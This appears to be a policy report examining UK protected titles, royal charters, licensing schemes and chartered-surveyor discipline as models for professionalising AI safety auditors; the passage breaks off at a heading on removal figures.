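# Protected titles without licensing: what chartered status would and would not guarantee about AI safety auditors

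## Titles, registers and licences: what each one controls

A protected title is one that only people who meet set conditions may lawfully use, such as "Architect" or "Chartered Engineer" in Britain. Unlike a licence, it does not restrict who may do the work. Anyone in the UK may draw up plans for a house and charge for them, but only people on a public register may call themselves architects when they do. An architect removed from the register for misconduct can still design houses without using the title.

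The UK government's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium has been examining since June 2026 whether a similar arrangement would suit people who check AI systems. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and auditing is one form of it. *Quality assurance*, an Ada Lovelace Institute research project on turning AI assurance into a profession, includes protected titles as one possible component, alongside training, codes of conduct, membership bodies and regular checks of competence.

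In the UK, the name "AI auditor" alone currently proves nothing about the person using it, so it gives a customer or insurer no reason to trust an AI auditor's finding that a model's safeguards are adequate. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators* (May 2025) lists every profession in which the law demands particular qualifications or experience of anyone who does certain work or uses a protected title. The list includes farriers, ships' cooks, commercial balloon pilots and statutory auditors, who carry out the audits of company accounts that the law requires, but not AI auditors. The word "auditor" is also absent from *Annex C* (July 2026), a non-exhaustive list by Companies House, the company registrar, of names whose misuse could be a crime. Some organisations sell certificates in AI auditing, but nobody needs one to use the name.

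### From no control to a licence

Parliament reserved the title "architect" but left "golf-course architect" and "landscape architect" free, so someone who has never designed a golf course may call themselves a golf-course architect and look for clients. (The title "engineer" is also free.) A client whose course floods may have a claim under the contract, but there is no register to check before hiring.

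Certification is voluntary for removal firms: a firm may join the National Guild of Removers and Storers and display its logo, but firms that don't join may still move furniture. Voluntary schemes can also cover individuals. In *How the government decides which professions should be regulated*, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and others, describes a voluntary register once under discussion for adult social care workers in England. Nobody would have had to join, and the law would not have protected a title or any part of the work.

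In building design, "architect" is a protected title. The *Architect* entry in the Regulated Professions Register, the government's online directory of professions, gives the reserved activities as "None - restrictions apply to use of title only". The title is still informative, because under the long-standing route its holder has two degrees or their equivalent, at least 24 months of practical experience and a pass in a professional practice examination.

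Gas engineers need a licence to practise, which means that only approved people may legally do the work, whatever they call themselves. Somerset Council tells residents that anyone who does gas work on their property must by law be on the Gas Safe Register and authorised for the type of equipment involved. Each engineer carries a card showing a licence number and the kinds of gas work the holder may do. An unregistered "heating handyman" who offers to fit a boiler breaks the law, as does someone who falsely claims to be registered. Gas work is regulated by activity, whereas architecture is regulated by title, so neither an unregistered designer nor a client who knowingly hires one has done anything wrong.

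### Friedman's three levels

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished registration, certification and licensing. Under registration, people who do a certain kind of work must put their names on an official list, and nobody willing to sign can be turned away. Friedman's example is the taxi driver, whose number in the cab lets a robbed passenger trace him. Under certification, a government agency attests that a person has certain skills but cannot stop others from using them. In most American states at the time, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, anyone who does the work without a licence faces a fine or jail.

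Friedman's terms do not match British usage exactly. His "certification" means a protected title, and the Regulated Professions Register does list architects under "Certification". Elsewhere in Britain, the word more loosely means a statement by any body that a person, process or product meets a standard. The bodies that keep British professional registers also refuse some applicants, which never happens under registration in Friedman's sense.

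Friedman argued that even state certification needs a special reason, because private bodies can do the job, as department stores do for the goods they sell and testing laboratories do for industrial products. He accepted that there may be such a reason when a private certifier cannot charge everyone who benefits, since buyers can pass the information on. He thought licensing needed a much stronger justification. Its usual defence is that the public cannot judge competence, and Friedman replied that a certificate already tells people what they need to know. If we still choose an uncertified practitioner, he wrote, "that is our business". Certification also limits the damage when members of an occupation capture the scheme, as he expected them to. If they keep newcomers out and push up prices, customers can still go to people without the certificate, but licensing removes that option. He called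 certification without licensure "a half-way house" and could see no case, medicine included, in which licensing was the better choice.

This argument is strongest when the person who chooses the practitioner is also the person who gets hurt. Friedman acknowledged that an incompetent doctor may start an epidemic among people who never chose that doctor, and he treated such harm to third parties as the main respectable argument for a licence. An AI safety audit looks much like the epidemic case. The developer typically picks and pays the auditor, while the people exposed to a dangerous model have no part in the choice. A developer who wants a lenient report may even prefer an auditor without the title, so the freedom to hire one, which protects Friedman's customers from high prices, would let the developer avoid scrutiny.

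But Friedman's warning about capture also applies to AI auditing, because in a small new field the people best placed to write the entry rules are those already selling audits. Friedman also observed that occupations press for registration to become certification and for certification to become licensing. American accountancy was already moving toward licensing when he wrote, with more and more tasks closed to accountants without the certificate.

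### How the law protects a title

A professional title in Britain gets its legal force from an Act of Parliament, a royal charter, or the general law against misleading people in trade. The government's guidance *Check which professions are regulated in the UK* (2023) distinguishes professions regulated by law from those that chartered bodies regulate by granting a status.

An Act gives the strongest protection, because misusing the title can itself be a crime. Section 20 of the *Architects Act 1997* bars anyone who is not on the register from practising or trading under a name that includes the word "architect", with exceptions for "landscape architect" and "golf-course architect". Salaried staff can count as practising. A company may use the word in its name only if a registered architect controls and manages its architectural work and does not do the same for another company. The Architects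 Registration Board's *Title Protection Policy* confirms that an individual who breaks the rule in business or practice commits an offence. The board does not have to show that the person took clients from anyone or did the work badly.

Chartered titles usually lack that backing. The Engineering Council's *Our professional titles* describes "Chartered Engineer" and its companion titles as protected "by civil law under our Royal Charter" and open only to people currently on the national register. A body of this kind can discipline its own members, but to stop an outsider it has to find the misuse, pay lawyers and persuade a judge. Three accountancy institutes did this in 2020, according to *Injunction bans unrecognised accounting institute from misleading public* (2020), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). A Brussels company calling itself the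 European Institute of Chartered Accountants was selling qualifications online and using the letters CA and FCA without authority. The High Court banned the company and its directors from claiming any link with the three institutes, and from using "chartered accountants", "CA" or "FCA" in connection with education, certification or training. They would risk contempt of court only if they disobeyed. The order covered only that company and its directors, so stopping the next imitator would take another case. Large accountancy bodies can afford repeated litigation, but a new body for AI auditors, funded by a few hundred members' subscriptions, might not be able to.

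The general law protects names that have neither an Act nor a charter behind them. Passing off is the civil wrong of trading on another's reputation by misrepresenting one's goods or services as connected with theirs. The National Guild of Removers and Storers has sued for it repeatedly. NIPC Law's *Damages for Passing off* (2018) discusses a firm that had never belonged to the guild but had put its logo in a Yellow Pages advertisement. The judge awarded £200 for each week the advertisement had appeared, plus interest, guided by the guild's own penalty for former members who kept using the logo. The barristers' magazine Counsel, in *The National Guild of Removers and Storers Ltd v Statham and others*, reported another win, over defendants who let their membership lapse and left up comments suggesting that they still belonged. Passing off therefore covers both firms that never joined and former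 members who still claim to belong. But the judge in the first case calculated the award on a "user" basis, as a reasonable fee for using the logo, and at £200 a week it looks more like a licence fee than a punishment.

Professional bodies can also use trade marks to protect titles, including collective marks, which an association owns and its members use. In *Advised Chartered Body on Decision of the Privy Council*, the law firm Armstrong Teasdale describes advising a client on a possible infringement action after the Privy Council provisionally let a competing chartered body use a title that the firm calls infringing. This is one side's account, but it suggests that the Privy Council's approval of a title may not settle a trade mark dispute.

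False claims about qualifications can also break consumer law on misleading trade practices. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a trader who gives consumers false information about a product or about the trader commits an offence if it is likely to change what the average consumer decides. Local trading standards authorities must enforce the ban in Great Britain, and the Competition and Markets Authority may. Schedule 20, in force since April 2025, adds practices that count as unfair in all circumstances, including displaying a quality mark without authorisation and falsely claiming to have a body's approval or to have signed a code of conduct. The Act defines a consumer as an individual acting wholly or mainly outside business, which excludes a hospital trust or bank that buys an AI system and a developer who hires an auditor.

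The narrower *Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008* protect business buyers. They prohibit advertising that deceives traders and is likely to affect their economic behaviour, or that for the same reasons injures a competitor. A court must consider what an advertisement conveys about the advertiser's qualifications and the results of tests or checks on the product. A developer that told corporate customers its model had passed an audit that never took place would clearly risk breaching the regulations.

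General law against false or misleading statements is harder to apply to an auditor who did carry out some kind of check, but did it badly after a weekend course. Someone must show that the auditor's statement was false or misleading, and "AI auditor" has no settled meaning for a court to compare with the facts. "Chartered accountant" does, because a person is either on an institute's list or not. A protected title therefore makes some lies easier to prove, which may be its least noticed benefit.

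### The word "chartered" in company names

A separate control covers the names of businesses. Ministers included "Charter" and "Chartered" in the *Company, Limited Liability Partnership and Business Names (Sensitive Words and Expressions) Regulations* (2014), so a business that wants either word in its name needs approval under the *Companies Act 2006*. According to the July 2024 version of Companies House's *Annex A*, an applicant who wants "Chartered" must send a letter from a professional body confirming the right to the title, and a would-be professional body must prove that it has a royal charter. A name such as "Chartered Flights" needs no such proof. Some titles face a stricter rule. For example, no company may put "Chartered Surveyor" in its registered name, though a practice may trade under the phrase if the surveyors' institution does not object.

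According to Companies House's *Taking a responsible approach to company names* (2025), its systems automatically stop any proposed name containing a sensitive word so that staff can review it. The registrar can also order a company to change a name that should not have been registered. This enforcement is cheap and early, and the profession does not have to sue anyone. But the check covers only business names, not what people write in a biography, a tender or the signature block of an audit report.

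The list is rather odd in which AI auditing terms it restricts. To use "Assurance" in its name, a firm needs a letter of non-objection from the Financial Conduct Authority, presumably because the word can also refer to insurance. "Accredited" needs a letter from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, and "Audit Office" needs the consent of a public audit body. "Auditor" on its own is not on the list, so it is the easiest of these words to register, even though it sounds the most like a finding of fact.

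### Royal charters and the Privy Council's criteria

A royal charter is a document through which the monarch gives an organisation legal personality and sets its objects, constitution and powers. The King grants it under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown holds without an Act of Parliament, on the advice of the Privy Council, a body of formal advisers. The Privy Council Office, in *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters*, counts more than 1,000 grants. Before the nineteenth century, a charter was the main way to incorporate an organisation, such as a university or a trading company. After Parliament made ordinary incorporation easy, charters became a mark of distinction. Since the 1950s, applicants have had to show that they exist primarily to advance the public interest.

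New charters are rare. For professional bodies, the Privy Council Office's *Applying for the grant of a Royal Charter* gives four main criteria:

- **Field and size.** The members should belong to a unique profession, and the body should have most of the people eligible to join, without significant overlap with other bodies. There is no minimum number.
- **Qualifications.** Corporate members, broadly the full members, should have at least a first degree in a relevant discipline.
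- **Finances and record.** The body should be financially sound and have a track record over a number of years.
- **Public interest.** There should be a convincing case for government regulation of the body, because later changes to its charter and bye-laws need government approval.

A body that meets all four may still fail. The first and third look hardest for an occupation only a few years old, since several organisations may be competing for members and none will have a long record.

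The procedure favours applicants that nobody opposes. A body first sends an informal memorandum on its history, membership, finances and standing. If the advisers are broadly supportive, officials and the relevant departments work through a draft charter. The body then submits a formal petition, which the office publishes for eight weeks so that others can object. An application that draws a counter-petition is unlikely to succeed, so bodies collect support beforehand. UK Fundraising's *Institute of Fundraising to apply formally for Chartered status* (2019) describes an applicant that had the support of the Charity Commission, the Scottish Charity Regulator, the Fundraising Regulator and the charities' umbrella body NCVO before it petitioned. The official costs are small, at about £500 a page for printing and £700 for sealing as of April 2026.

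A body with a charter needs separate approval to call its members "chartered". According to the Privy Council Office's *Chartered designation guidance*, it should normally have held its charter for some years before applying. The application must cover entry standards (usually master's level or equivalent skills and experience), continuing professional development, and complaints and disciplinary procedures. The body must also consult others in its field, and the proposed title must not confuse the public. Readers can look up an unfamiliar title and its awarding body in the office's public list, *Chartered designations*. The office offers no assurance about the standards behind titles it has not approved.

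Once a charter exists, the state does much less than the phrase "government regulation" in the criteria implies. A chartered body needs the Privy Council's approval for changes it proposes, but the Council cannot order changes. It also cannot investigate the body or hear complaints against it, so anyone with a grievance has to go to the body itself and then to the courts. The Privy Council Office knows of no charter revoked since the time of Charles II. A third party could ask a court to declare a charter forfeit through a writ of *scire facias*, but the last such case was in 1853. A chartered body that disciplines its members weakly is therefore unlikely to face action from the Crown. The constraints on it are its own rules, its reputation and, in the last resort, Parliament.

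### Four questions for any title

Names and legal forms vary so much between professions that it helps to ask the same things of each. Who may use the name? Who may do the work? Who can take the name away? And what may the person still do afterwards? The answers for the everyday cases, and for AI auditors as things stand, are these:

| | Who may use the name | Who may do the work | Who can take the name away | What the person may still do |
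|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI auditor | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Everything |
| Guild removal firm | Guild members | Anyone | The guild | All removals, without the logo |
| Architect | People on the register | Anyone | The Architects Registration Board | Design buildings under another name |
| Gas Safe engineer | People on the register | People on the register, for their authorised types of work | The body that keeps the register | No gas work that requires registration |

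Advertisements for a profession tend to omit the effect of removal, shown in the last column. A gas engineer who is removed can no longer do gas work. For an architect or a guild member, the penalty depends on how much customers will pay for the title. It can be ruinous where clients and insurers insist on the title and trivial where they do not.

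## Chartered engineers: a protected title with the work left open

Anyone in the UK may call themselves an engineer and charge for engineering work. Only people on a national register may use the titles Chartered Engineer, Incorporated Engineer, Engineering Technician and Information and Communications Technology (ICT) Technician. The Engineering Council, a charity with a royal charter dating from 1981, keeps the register and sets the standards for joining it. It leaves all assessment of applicants to the 40 professional engineering institutions it licenses, including the Institution of Civil Engineers and the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

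The register is slowly shrinking. At the end of 2025 it held 211,574 people, 78% of them Chartered Engineers, according to the Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025*. A year earlier it held 214,671, and the Engineering Council's *Annual Registration Statistics Summary 2024* (2025) put the fall over the previous seven years at 3%. These totals don't measure how many engineers work in Britain, because about a fifth of registrants live abroad and 37,313 are aged 70 or over, roughly five times as many as are under 30.

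### From application to the register

A bridge designer with a civil engineering degree and ten years' experience who wants to become a Chartered Engineer must meet the UK Standard for Professional Engineering Competence and Commitment (UK-SPEC), which the Council first published in 2003. Applicants have to show that they can do professional work to the required level, and that they will maintain that ability, follow a professional code and take an active part in the profession. Each institution adopts its own version of the standard for its branch of engineering, and that version must meet UK-SPEC.

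The Engineering Council's *Regulations for Registration* (2025) set out the procedure for becoming chartered. The designer first sends in documents, which may include a career history, a training record and evidence of learning on the job. A degree from a course that an institution has accredited can show that the designer has the underlying knowledge. Someone without one can still become chartered, for example by writing a technical report. Two registrants assess the report and then discuss it with the applicant in an interview.

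If the initial assessors recommend it, the designer moves on to an interview, which is compulsory for Chartered and Incorporated Engineers and optional for technicians. Two trained assessors, both registrants, conduct the interview and review the documents. At least one must hold the title the designer wants or a higher one, and at least one must have relevant engineering experience. The designer gets the title only if both assessors recommend it and a committee with a majority of registrants agrees. The committee cannot grant a conditional pass. An unsuccessful applicant may appeal against how the institution ran the process but not against its judgement, and an appeal panel can recommend at most a chance to repeat part of the review.

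The cost of registering as a Chartered Engineer is modest. An applicant through the Chartered Institution of Civil Engineering Surveyors (CICES) pays £499 in application fees, then £62.21 for initial registration and £47.84 a year, on top of the institution's own subscription (CICES, *Registration grades*).

This system depends on engineers judging other engineers, because a lay panel could not tell whether someone's bridge calculations were sound. But an institution gains a paying member whenever an applicant passes, which gives it a reason to be generous. To guard against this, the Council checks the institutions, and in 2025 it carried out 13 licence reviews and 28 risk assessments. Even so, its trustees see a high risk that the institutions responsible for most of the register will depart from the rules more often because key staff are leaving.

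### What the institutions check again

The institution assesses the designer's competence once. After that, the designer keeps the title by paying annual fees and following the institution's code of conduct. Nobody interviews them again or looks at their recent bridges. Under the *Engineering Council Regulations* (Ingram, 2025), a member expelled for misconduct also loses registration, and cannot avoid this by switching institutions while the case is open.

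The only routine check after entry is of continuing professional development, the learning that registrants are supposed to do throughout their careers. Since January 2026 each institution has had to sample the records of at least 5% of its registrants every year and give them feedback. The average person joins the register at 34 and leaves at 59. If an institution picks 5% at random each year, an engineer registered for those 25 years has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of never being sampled. Institutions must also have a process for removing people who persistently ignore requests for their records, but they are not required to remove someone who answers promptly with a thin record.

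Engineers face a fuller check only in unusual circumstances. An engineer who moves to another institution must show it their latest development record, and the new institution may ask for more evidence. An engineer who applies to return after a suspension must go through a professional review. University courses get closer attention than their graduates, because an institution may recognise a course for no more than five years before it has to consider renewal.

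A client who looks up a chartered bridge designer learns that two assessors and a committee found them competent at some point, perhaps decades ago, and that no institution has since expelled them. That may be enough for bridge design, but it would be much less useful for judging someone who tests AI models, where a method learned two years ago may already be useless. The Engineering Council's rules do allow specialist standards to add periodic revalidation. According to the Council's *Standards Review 2026* (2026), working groups are redrafting UK-SPEC and the registration rules as part of a review of the main standards, with a public consultation planned for early 2027.

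### Why the Council leaves the word and the work alone

In 2011 the Engineering Council's board set up a working group on the status and title of engineers, and in March 2012 it agreed a policy statement, which the Council's *FAQs* reproduce with further arguments. The Council argues that the word "engineer" is too common to control, that restricting engineering practice would stifle innovation, and that the specific titles already give the public what it needs.

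People have used "engineer" loosely for centuries, often for anyone involved in designing, making, running or repairing technical things. The Council calls any attempt to legislate on the word's use "totally impractical" and thinks it would annoy people for no good purpose. Complaints about loose usage go back at least to 1820, when Thomas Telford, accepting the first presidency of the Institution of Civil Engineers, objected in a letter to "unskilful and illiterate persons taking upon themselves the name". The Engineer's *Protected species* reprints the letter.

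In a poll reported in the same article, 82.9% of more than 700 voters thought legal protection for "engineer" would improve the profession's status. The voters were self-selected readers of the magazine, and the question was about status, not safety. One reader, who had worked as a design engineer for 11 years without a chartered title, would have been dismayed to lose the right to use the word. A law protecting "engineer" would either take a job title away from many competent people or set the bar so low that clients could infer very little from the title.

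Experience abroad gives the Council some support. The Council points out that laws in Alberta and Queensland only partly protect the title, and that the courts do not always back them. Other countries protect a narrower phrase, such as "Professional Engineer", which the Council considers effectively the same as Britain's protection of "Chartered Engineer". That comparison is too generous to the British titles, because engineers must register in Canada but not in Britain.

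The argument from common usage is convincing for "engineer", but it depends on how many people already use the word. Parliament did reserve "architect" in the first half of the twentieth century. "AI auditor" is a recent phrase, and reserving it now would take the job title from far fewer people than reserving it in twenty years.

The Council argues that because engineering changes constantly, restricting who may practise it would risk stifling new ideas and would probably look anti-competitive. It gives no example of an innovation that licensing prevented. *The Engineer* says over-prescriptive registration in Canada contributed to a shortage of skilled people, and a 2006 law had to make it easier for professionals trained abroad to find work. This is evidence that licensing keeps competent people out, as Friedman complained, but only indirect evidence that it stifles innovation.

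A better argument for leaving practice open is that engineering is too varied for a single licence, since no one test could show that a person is fit to design both a microchip and a dam. But this counts only against licensing engineering as a whole. The Council accepts that some safety-critical work should be restricted, and says it would support specialist registers in other areas "when justified". It does not say what would justify one, which an AI safety regulator would need to know.

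The Council says its charter and bye-laws fully protect its four titles, and concludes that further legislation is unnecessary. The titles can protect the public on their own only if clients know what they mean and the Council catches people who use them falsely.

There is little evidence about the first. EngineeringUK's *Young people's views on professional registration* (2026) reports a survey of 10- to 13-year-olds at a science fair, of whom only 10% had heard of professional registration. This is weak evidence about the companies and public bodies that hire engineers.

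Before the 2012 statement, the Council took a different view on misuse and asked a government inquiry into engineering for statutory protection of the three titles it then had. It argued that this would make misuse easier to stop, according to Building's *Engineering Council proposes protection of title*. Andrew Ramsay, the chief executive at the time, later told The Engineer that the titles were effectively trade marks, and that the Council took people who falsely claimed to be Chartered Engineers to court and would "generally succeed". He did not say how many cases there had been.

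The Engineering Council still publishes no useful figures on misuse of its titles, and its trustees' report for 2025 gives no count of cases. Its *Fraudulent claims* describes three problems: people using the titles without being registered, fake job offers in which overseas engineers pay £200 or more for supposed registration, and applicants with degrees bought from bogus online universities. It reports a "huge increase" in bought degrees but gives no totals. The Council relies on registrants and the public to report misuse, so it is impossible to tell whether misuse is rare or seldom noticed. Any new chartered body for AI auditors would do well to publish counts of misuse cases from the start.

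The Council also has something to lose from a licence, though that does not make its arguments wrong. Ramsay told The Engineer that in other professions statutory registration had transferred control of codes of conduct, discipline and professional development from the profession to ministers. Once people had to pay a state-sponsored regulator, he added, many stopped paying to belong to their learned society. The institutions and EngineeringUK, a body funded by registration fees, appoint the Council's whole board, and those fees pay for most of the Council's work. Its trustees currently see a high risk that government reviews will end its regulatory role or hand its registers to someone else.

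Nigel Fine, then chief executive of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, suggested to The Engineer that government could strengthen the titles without restricting the word "engineer". It could require all civil service engineers to register and ask for registered engineers in contract proposals. Unregistered engineers could still legally do the work, but they would lose those jobs. A government department or an insurer could do the same for AI audits without waiting for Parliament.

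### Work that only approved people may do

Engineers do not need a general licence to practise, but the Engineering Council lists 16 areas of work, mostly related to safety, in which statute, regulations or industry standards reserve tasks for approved people. These areas include gas fitting, aircraft maintenance, quarry management, road tunnel safety and the care of cathedrals.

The legal basis for these restrictions varies. Regulations restrict who can do gas fitting. For railway signalling, the Council cites a licensing scheme run by the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers. For non-destructive testing (looking for flaws in a part without damaging it), it cites an international standard. An industry can therefore restrict some work without an Act of Parliament, by agreeing to use only approved people.

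These restrictions usually have little to do with chartered status. Being chartered does not entitle an engineer to fit a boiler, and gas fitters do not need to be chartered. The two systems have moved closer together for higher-risk buildings, such as tall blocks of flats. In May 2025 the Council launched a separate register for engineers and technicians who work on these buildings, with its own version of UK-SPEC, and five institutions can now assess applicants. The government will go further for fire engineers by legislating to regulate both their title and their function, according to Mondaq's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2*.

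### Reservoirs: a licence for one dangerous task

Reservoir work has required a licence for far longer. According to a notice in *The Structural Engineer*, "Reservoirs (Safety Provisions) Act, 1930 Appointments to Panels of Civil Engineers" (1931), owners would have to employ qualified civil engineers to design large reservoirs, supervise their construction and inspect them periodically. Only members of an official panel counted as qualified. The Reservoirs Act 1975 keeps the same basic arrangement.

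In England it covers "large raised reservoirs", which the Environment Agency's *All reservoir panel engineers* defines as those holding at least 25,000 cubic metres above ground level, about ten Olympic swimming pools. The owner has to appoint a panel engineer for construction work. If the reservoir is high-risk, meaning an uncontrolled release of water could endanger life, the owner also needs a supervising engineer and periodic inspections. Closing a reservoir requires an engineer too, and Natural Resources Wales' *Know when to appoint an engineer* says the owner's duties all continue until they have a copy of the engineer's certificate.

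There are several panels because reservoirs pose different problems. Members of the All Reservoirs Panel may work on any reservoir. The Environment Agency's *Non-impounding reservoir panel engineers* covers a narrower group, who work on reservoirs that do not block a river and that owners normally fill by pumping. A chartered title has no such limits. A Chartered Engineer who has spent a career on bridges can use the same title when offering to design a chemical plant, and only the code of conduct and the client's judgment limit this.

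Ministers appoint engineers to the panels after consulting the Institution of Civil Engineers on whether each applicant is "qualified and fit", according to the British Dam Society's *Panel Engineer Application*. The institution's Reservoirs Committee gives that advice, and it also wrote the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Guidance for Applicants Seeking Appointment or Reappointment* (2017). The environment secretary and the Welsh ministers set up the current joint panels for England and Wales in 2021, in a determination published by the Welsh Government (2021), and undertook to review them at least every five years. The profession therefore still judges technical competence, as it does for chartered titles, but its judgement is advisory.

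An appointment lasts five years, after which the engineer must reapply. An engineer whose term runs out may continue with an existing job for up to four years. Under the 1975 Act, the Secretary of State may remove a panel engineer found unfit, after consulting the institution. Removal from the panel, unlike the loss of a chartered title, ends the engineer's right to do the reserved work.

Friedman respected one argument for licensing, harm to third parties, and it applies to reservoirs because a failed dam can drown the people living below it. Under the panel system, the owner still picks the engineer, so the conflict of interest remains. But the owner must pick someone ministers have approved, and the engineer can lose the panel appointment.

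However, licensing can also lead to a shortage of engineers, as Friedman would have predicted. Defra's *The Future Supply of Engineers*, an independent review for the environment department and the Institution of Civil Engineers, followed a warning by a Professor Balmforth that the number of qualified reservoir engineers was falling while the number of regulated reservoirs grew. The review confirmed that there was a problem. The total number of panel engineers was stagnating, and the time each was willing and able to give to reservoir safety varied greatly. The shortage was worst among inspecting engineers, and Balmforth thought the trend could make reservoir safety checks unsustainable in the long term. Reservoir owners cannot use an unapproved engineer when the approved ones are busy. If the law reserved AI safety audits to a similar panel, developers would face the same shortage, probably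 from the start.

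## Chartered surveyors: how removal for misconduct works

Engineering illustrates how people earn a chartered title, but surveying better illustrates how they lose one, because the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) publishes its disciplinary decisions, often with full reasons.

Surveyors value land and buildings, inspect homes for buyers, map sites and control building costs. Anyone in the UK may do most of this work and call themselves a surveyor. "Chartered Surveyor" is a trade mark of RICS, according to its *Constitution of Regulatory Tribunal Rules* (2020), and only people RICS has admitted at the right grade may put AssocRICS (associate), MRICS (member) or FRICS (fellow) after their names. RICS's *Standards and Regulation Board annual report 2025* lists 142,521 members worldwide, including 28,683 trainees, and 10,030 regulated firms. RICS's disciplinary power comes from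 its royal charter and bye-laws and covers only these members, trainees and firms.

### From complaint to hearing

Anyone can start a case by writing to RICS. The *Regulatory Tribunal Rules* (RICS, 2024), last revised in March 2024, define an allegation as a written complaint or assertion and do not restrict who may make it. Cases can also begin with an RICS inspection visit, which is sometimes unannounced, according to *RICS disciplinary process*, a guide for surveyors by the law firm RPC.

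RICS's head of regulation, who runs its enforcement work, deals with the complaint first. Unless the complaint plainly could not amount to a case, the surveyor receives a copy with the relevant documents and has up to 28 days to reply. The head of regulation then decides whether there is a "realistic prospect" of establishing that the surveyor is liable to disciplinary action, and whether the matter is serious enough to pursue in the public interest. If the case stops here, the complainant receives reasons but cannot appeal, though new evidence can reopen the case.

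RICS handles minor breaches without going to the tribunal. A surveyor who fails to log training or answer RICS's questions can get a fixed penalty, which is a caution, a fine or both. If a surveyor admits another kind of breach, they and RICS can sign an order that may include a fine or conditions on membership.

When nobody seriously disputes the facts, a single tribunal member can decide the case in private from the documents. That member can expel a surveyor only for training breaches, for a crime that could carry a prison sentence, or for trying to resign while a serious case is pending. If either side rejects the decision within 14 days, a panel considers the case from the beginning.

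Other cases go to a disciplinary panel of three people, at least two of whom are not RICS members. Nobody on RICS's Governing Council or its Standards and Regulation Board may sit on the tribunal. Hearings are normally public. RICS has to prove the facts on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), a lower standard than in a criminal court. The panel then judges whether the conduct was serious enough to deserve disciplinary action.

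The panel may request witnesses and documents, but the rules give it no power to compel outsiders to supply them. This matters little for a home survey, because the buyer has the report and is usually the one complaining. It would matter more for an AI audit, because the developer would have most of the evidence and no reason to hand it over if it was happy with a lenient audit.

While a case is under way, a panel can suspend the surveyor for up to 18 months. RICS may ask for this when, for example, a surveyor trades without proper insurance (RICS, *Deciding Whether To Take Disciplinary Action*, 2020). In May 2026 a panel suspended one surveyor and his firm for the full 18 months (RICS, *Decision of the Disciplinary Panel considering the Interim Measures*, 2026).

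### Sanctions, appeal and publication

A panel can caution, reprimand, fine or expel a surveyor, or attach conditions to their membership. It can also require the surveyor to promise, for example, to stay out of one specialism until RICS is satisfied that they are competent in it. RICS's sanctions policy (2022) lists dishonesty, misappropriation of clients' money, gross incompetence and persistent refusal to cooperate among the likely grounds for expulsion. A third training breach within ten years of a caution carries a presumption of expulsion. The panel cannot order a surveyor to compensate a client. Clients have to seek compensation through a redress scheme or the courts, so complaining to RICS mostly benefits other people.

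An expelled surveyor has 28 days to appeal and must persuade the appeal panel that the decision was wrong. Expulsion normally takes effect only when the appeal ends. In RICS's *Decision of the Appeal Panel* (2026), a surveyor whom a panel had ordered expelled in September 2025 lost his appeal in May 2026. The chair of the Governing Council can also ask the appeal panel to review a sanction that looks too lenient. RICS's *Decision of the Appeal Panel* (2025) records that RICS sought a review of one surveyor's sanction and lost.

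Much of an expulsion's effect comes from publishing it. Under *Supplement 3 to the Sanctions Policy* (2022), RICS announces a hearing 14 days ahead and keeps an expulsion on its website for at least ten years. RICS expected some expelled surveyors to carry on working, so it may keep the notice up longer if the former member "continues to practise" in a way that could mislead the public about a link with RICS.

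### David McMullan's home surveys

David McMullan enrolled with RICS as a trainee in December 2014 and never qualified, but between October 2020 and July 2023 he signed home survey reports as "David McMullan AssocRICS". RICS's *Disciplinary Panel Hearing Case of David McMullan* (2026) describes what followed.

In August 2023 McMullan called RICS and said he was doing reports although he was not a member. Staff referred him to the regulation department, but RICS has no record of him contacting it again about this. The case began only in January 2024, when a Mr Chan complained. Chan's firm had been referring work to McMullan, believing he was an associate, and Chan supplied three of the reports.

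RICS wrote to McMullan in February. He replied that he had told Chan he was not chartered, and that Chan had asked why he didn't sign with the letters. He said he had "stupidly agreed" because he feared losing his only income. When an investigator asked if there were other reports, he said that as far as he recalled these were all of them. Two more then turned up, and he accepted that he had written many others over three years.

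Both sides agreed to a decision on the papers, without a hearing. In April 2026 a panel of two lay members and one surveyor considered a 260-page file. McMullan admitted using the letters but did not fully admit dishonesty, so the panel had to decide whether he had been dishonest. It concluded that he knew he was not an associate and that ordinary decent people would call his conduct dishonest.

The panel then considered the sanctions in increasing order of severity. It rejected conditions because honesty is already expected of every member, and a fine because it would not protect the public. It expelled McMullan and ordered him to pay £2,398.50 in costs. The expulsion came 27 months after the complaint and five and a half years after the first false signature.

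McMullan lost his place as a trainee, and with it his current route to earning the letters he had been using after his name. His name will stay on a public list of expulsions for years. But he may still inspect houses and sell reports on them, provided he does not claim an RICS status. The charges concerned only his use of the letters, so the panel did not need to assess the quality of his surveys.

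RICS could discipline him only because he had enrolled as a trainee. If he had been an outsider, it could only have used trade mark law or complained to trading standards.

### Life after expulsion

A full member has more to lose than a trainee, because clients may have hired them for the title. Fighting an expulsion can also be expensive. The Negotiator's *Surveying firm chief loses appeal against RICS expulsion* reports that Nicholas Prinse, who ran a surveying firm, lost his appeal and had to pay £53,580 in costs. The panel had found deliberate and repeated dishonesty, but no evidence that clients had lost money. Prinse still disputes the complaints.

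RICS requires members who value homes as part of its standard "Level 2" survey to belong to its Valuer Registration Scheme, which had 15,736 members in 2025. RICS's *Disciplinary Panel Hearing Case of Mark Zimmermann* (2026) concerns a chartered surveyor whose registration lapsed in April 2021 because he did not renew it. In November 2023 he issued a survey and valuation stating that he still belonged to the scheme, and the panel found this dishonest. The scheme works like a licence to practise, but it binds only RICS members. An expelled surveyor loses the title but is no longer bound by the scheme, and can value homes for any client who does not ask for an RICS valuation.

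A few outside rules give RICS registration legal weight. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, firms supervised by certain professional bodies, including RICS, can do limited financial work connected with their main service, such as some insurance business, without authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. RICS had 531 UK firms in this scheme in 2025, and a firm that it removed would need another form of permission to continue that work. Until June 2023, charity trustees in England and Wales generally had to get a report from a "qualified surveyor", in practice an RICS member, before selling land. They can now also use some advisers from other bodies.

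### How many surveyors RICS removes

The regulation board's figures for 2025 narrow sharply at each stage:

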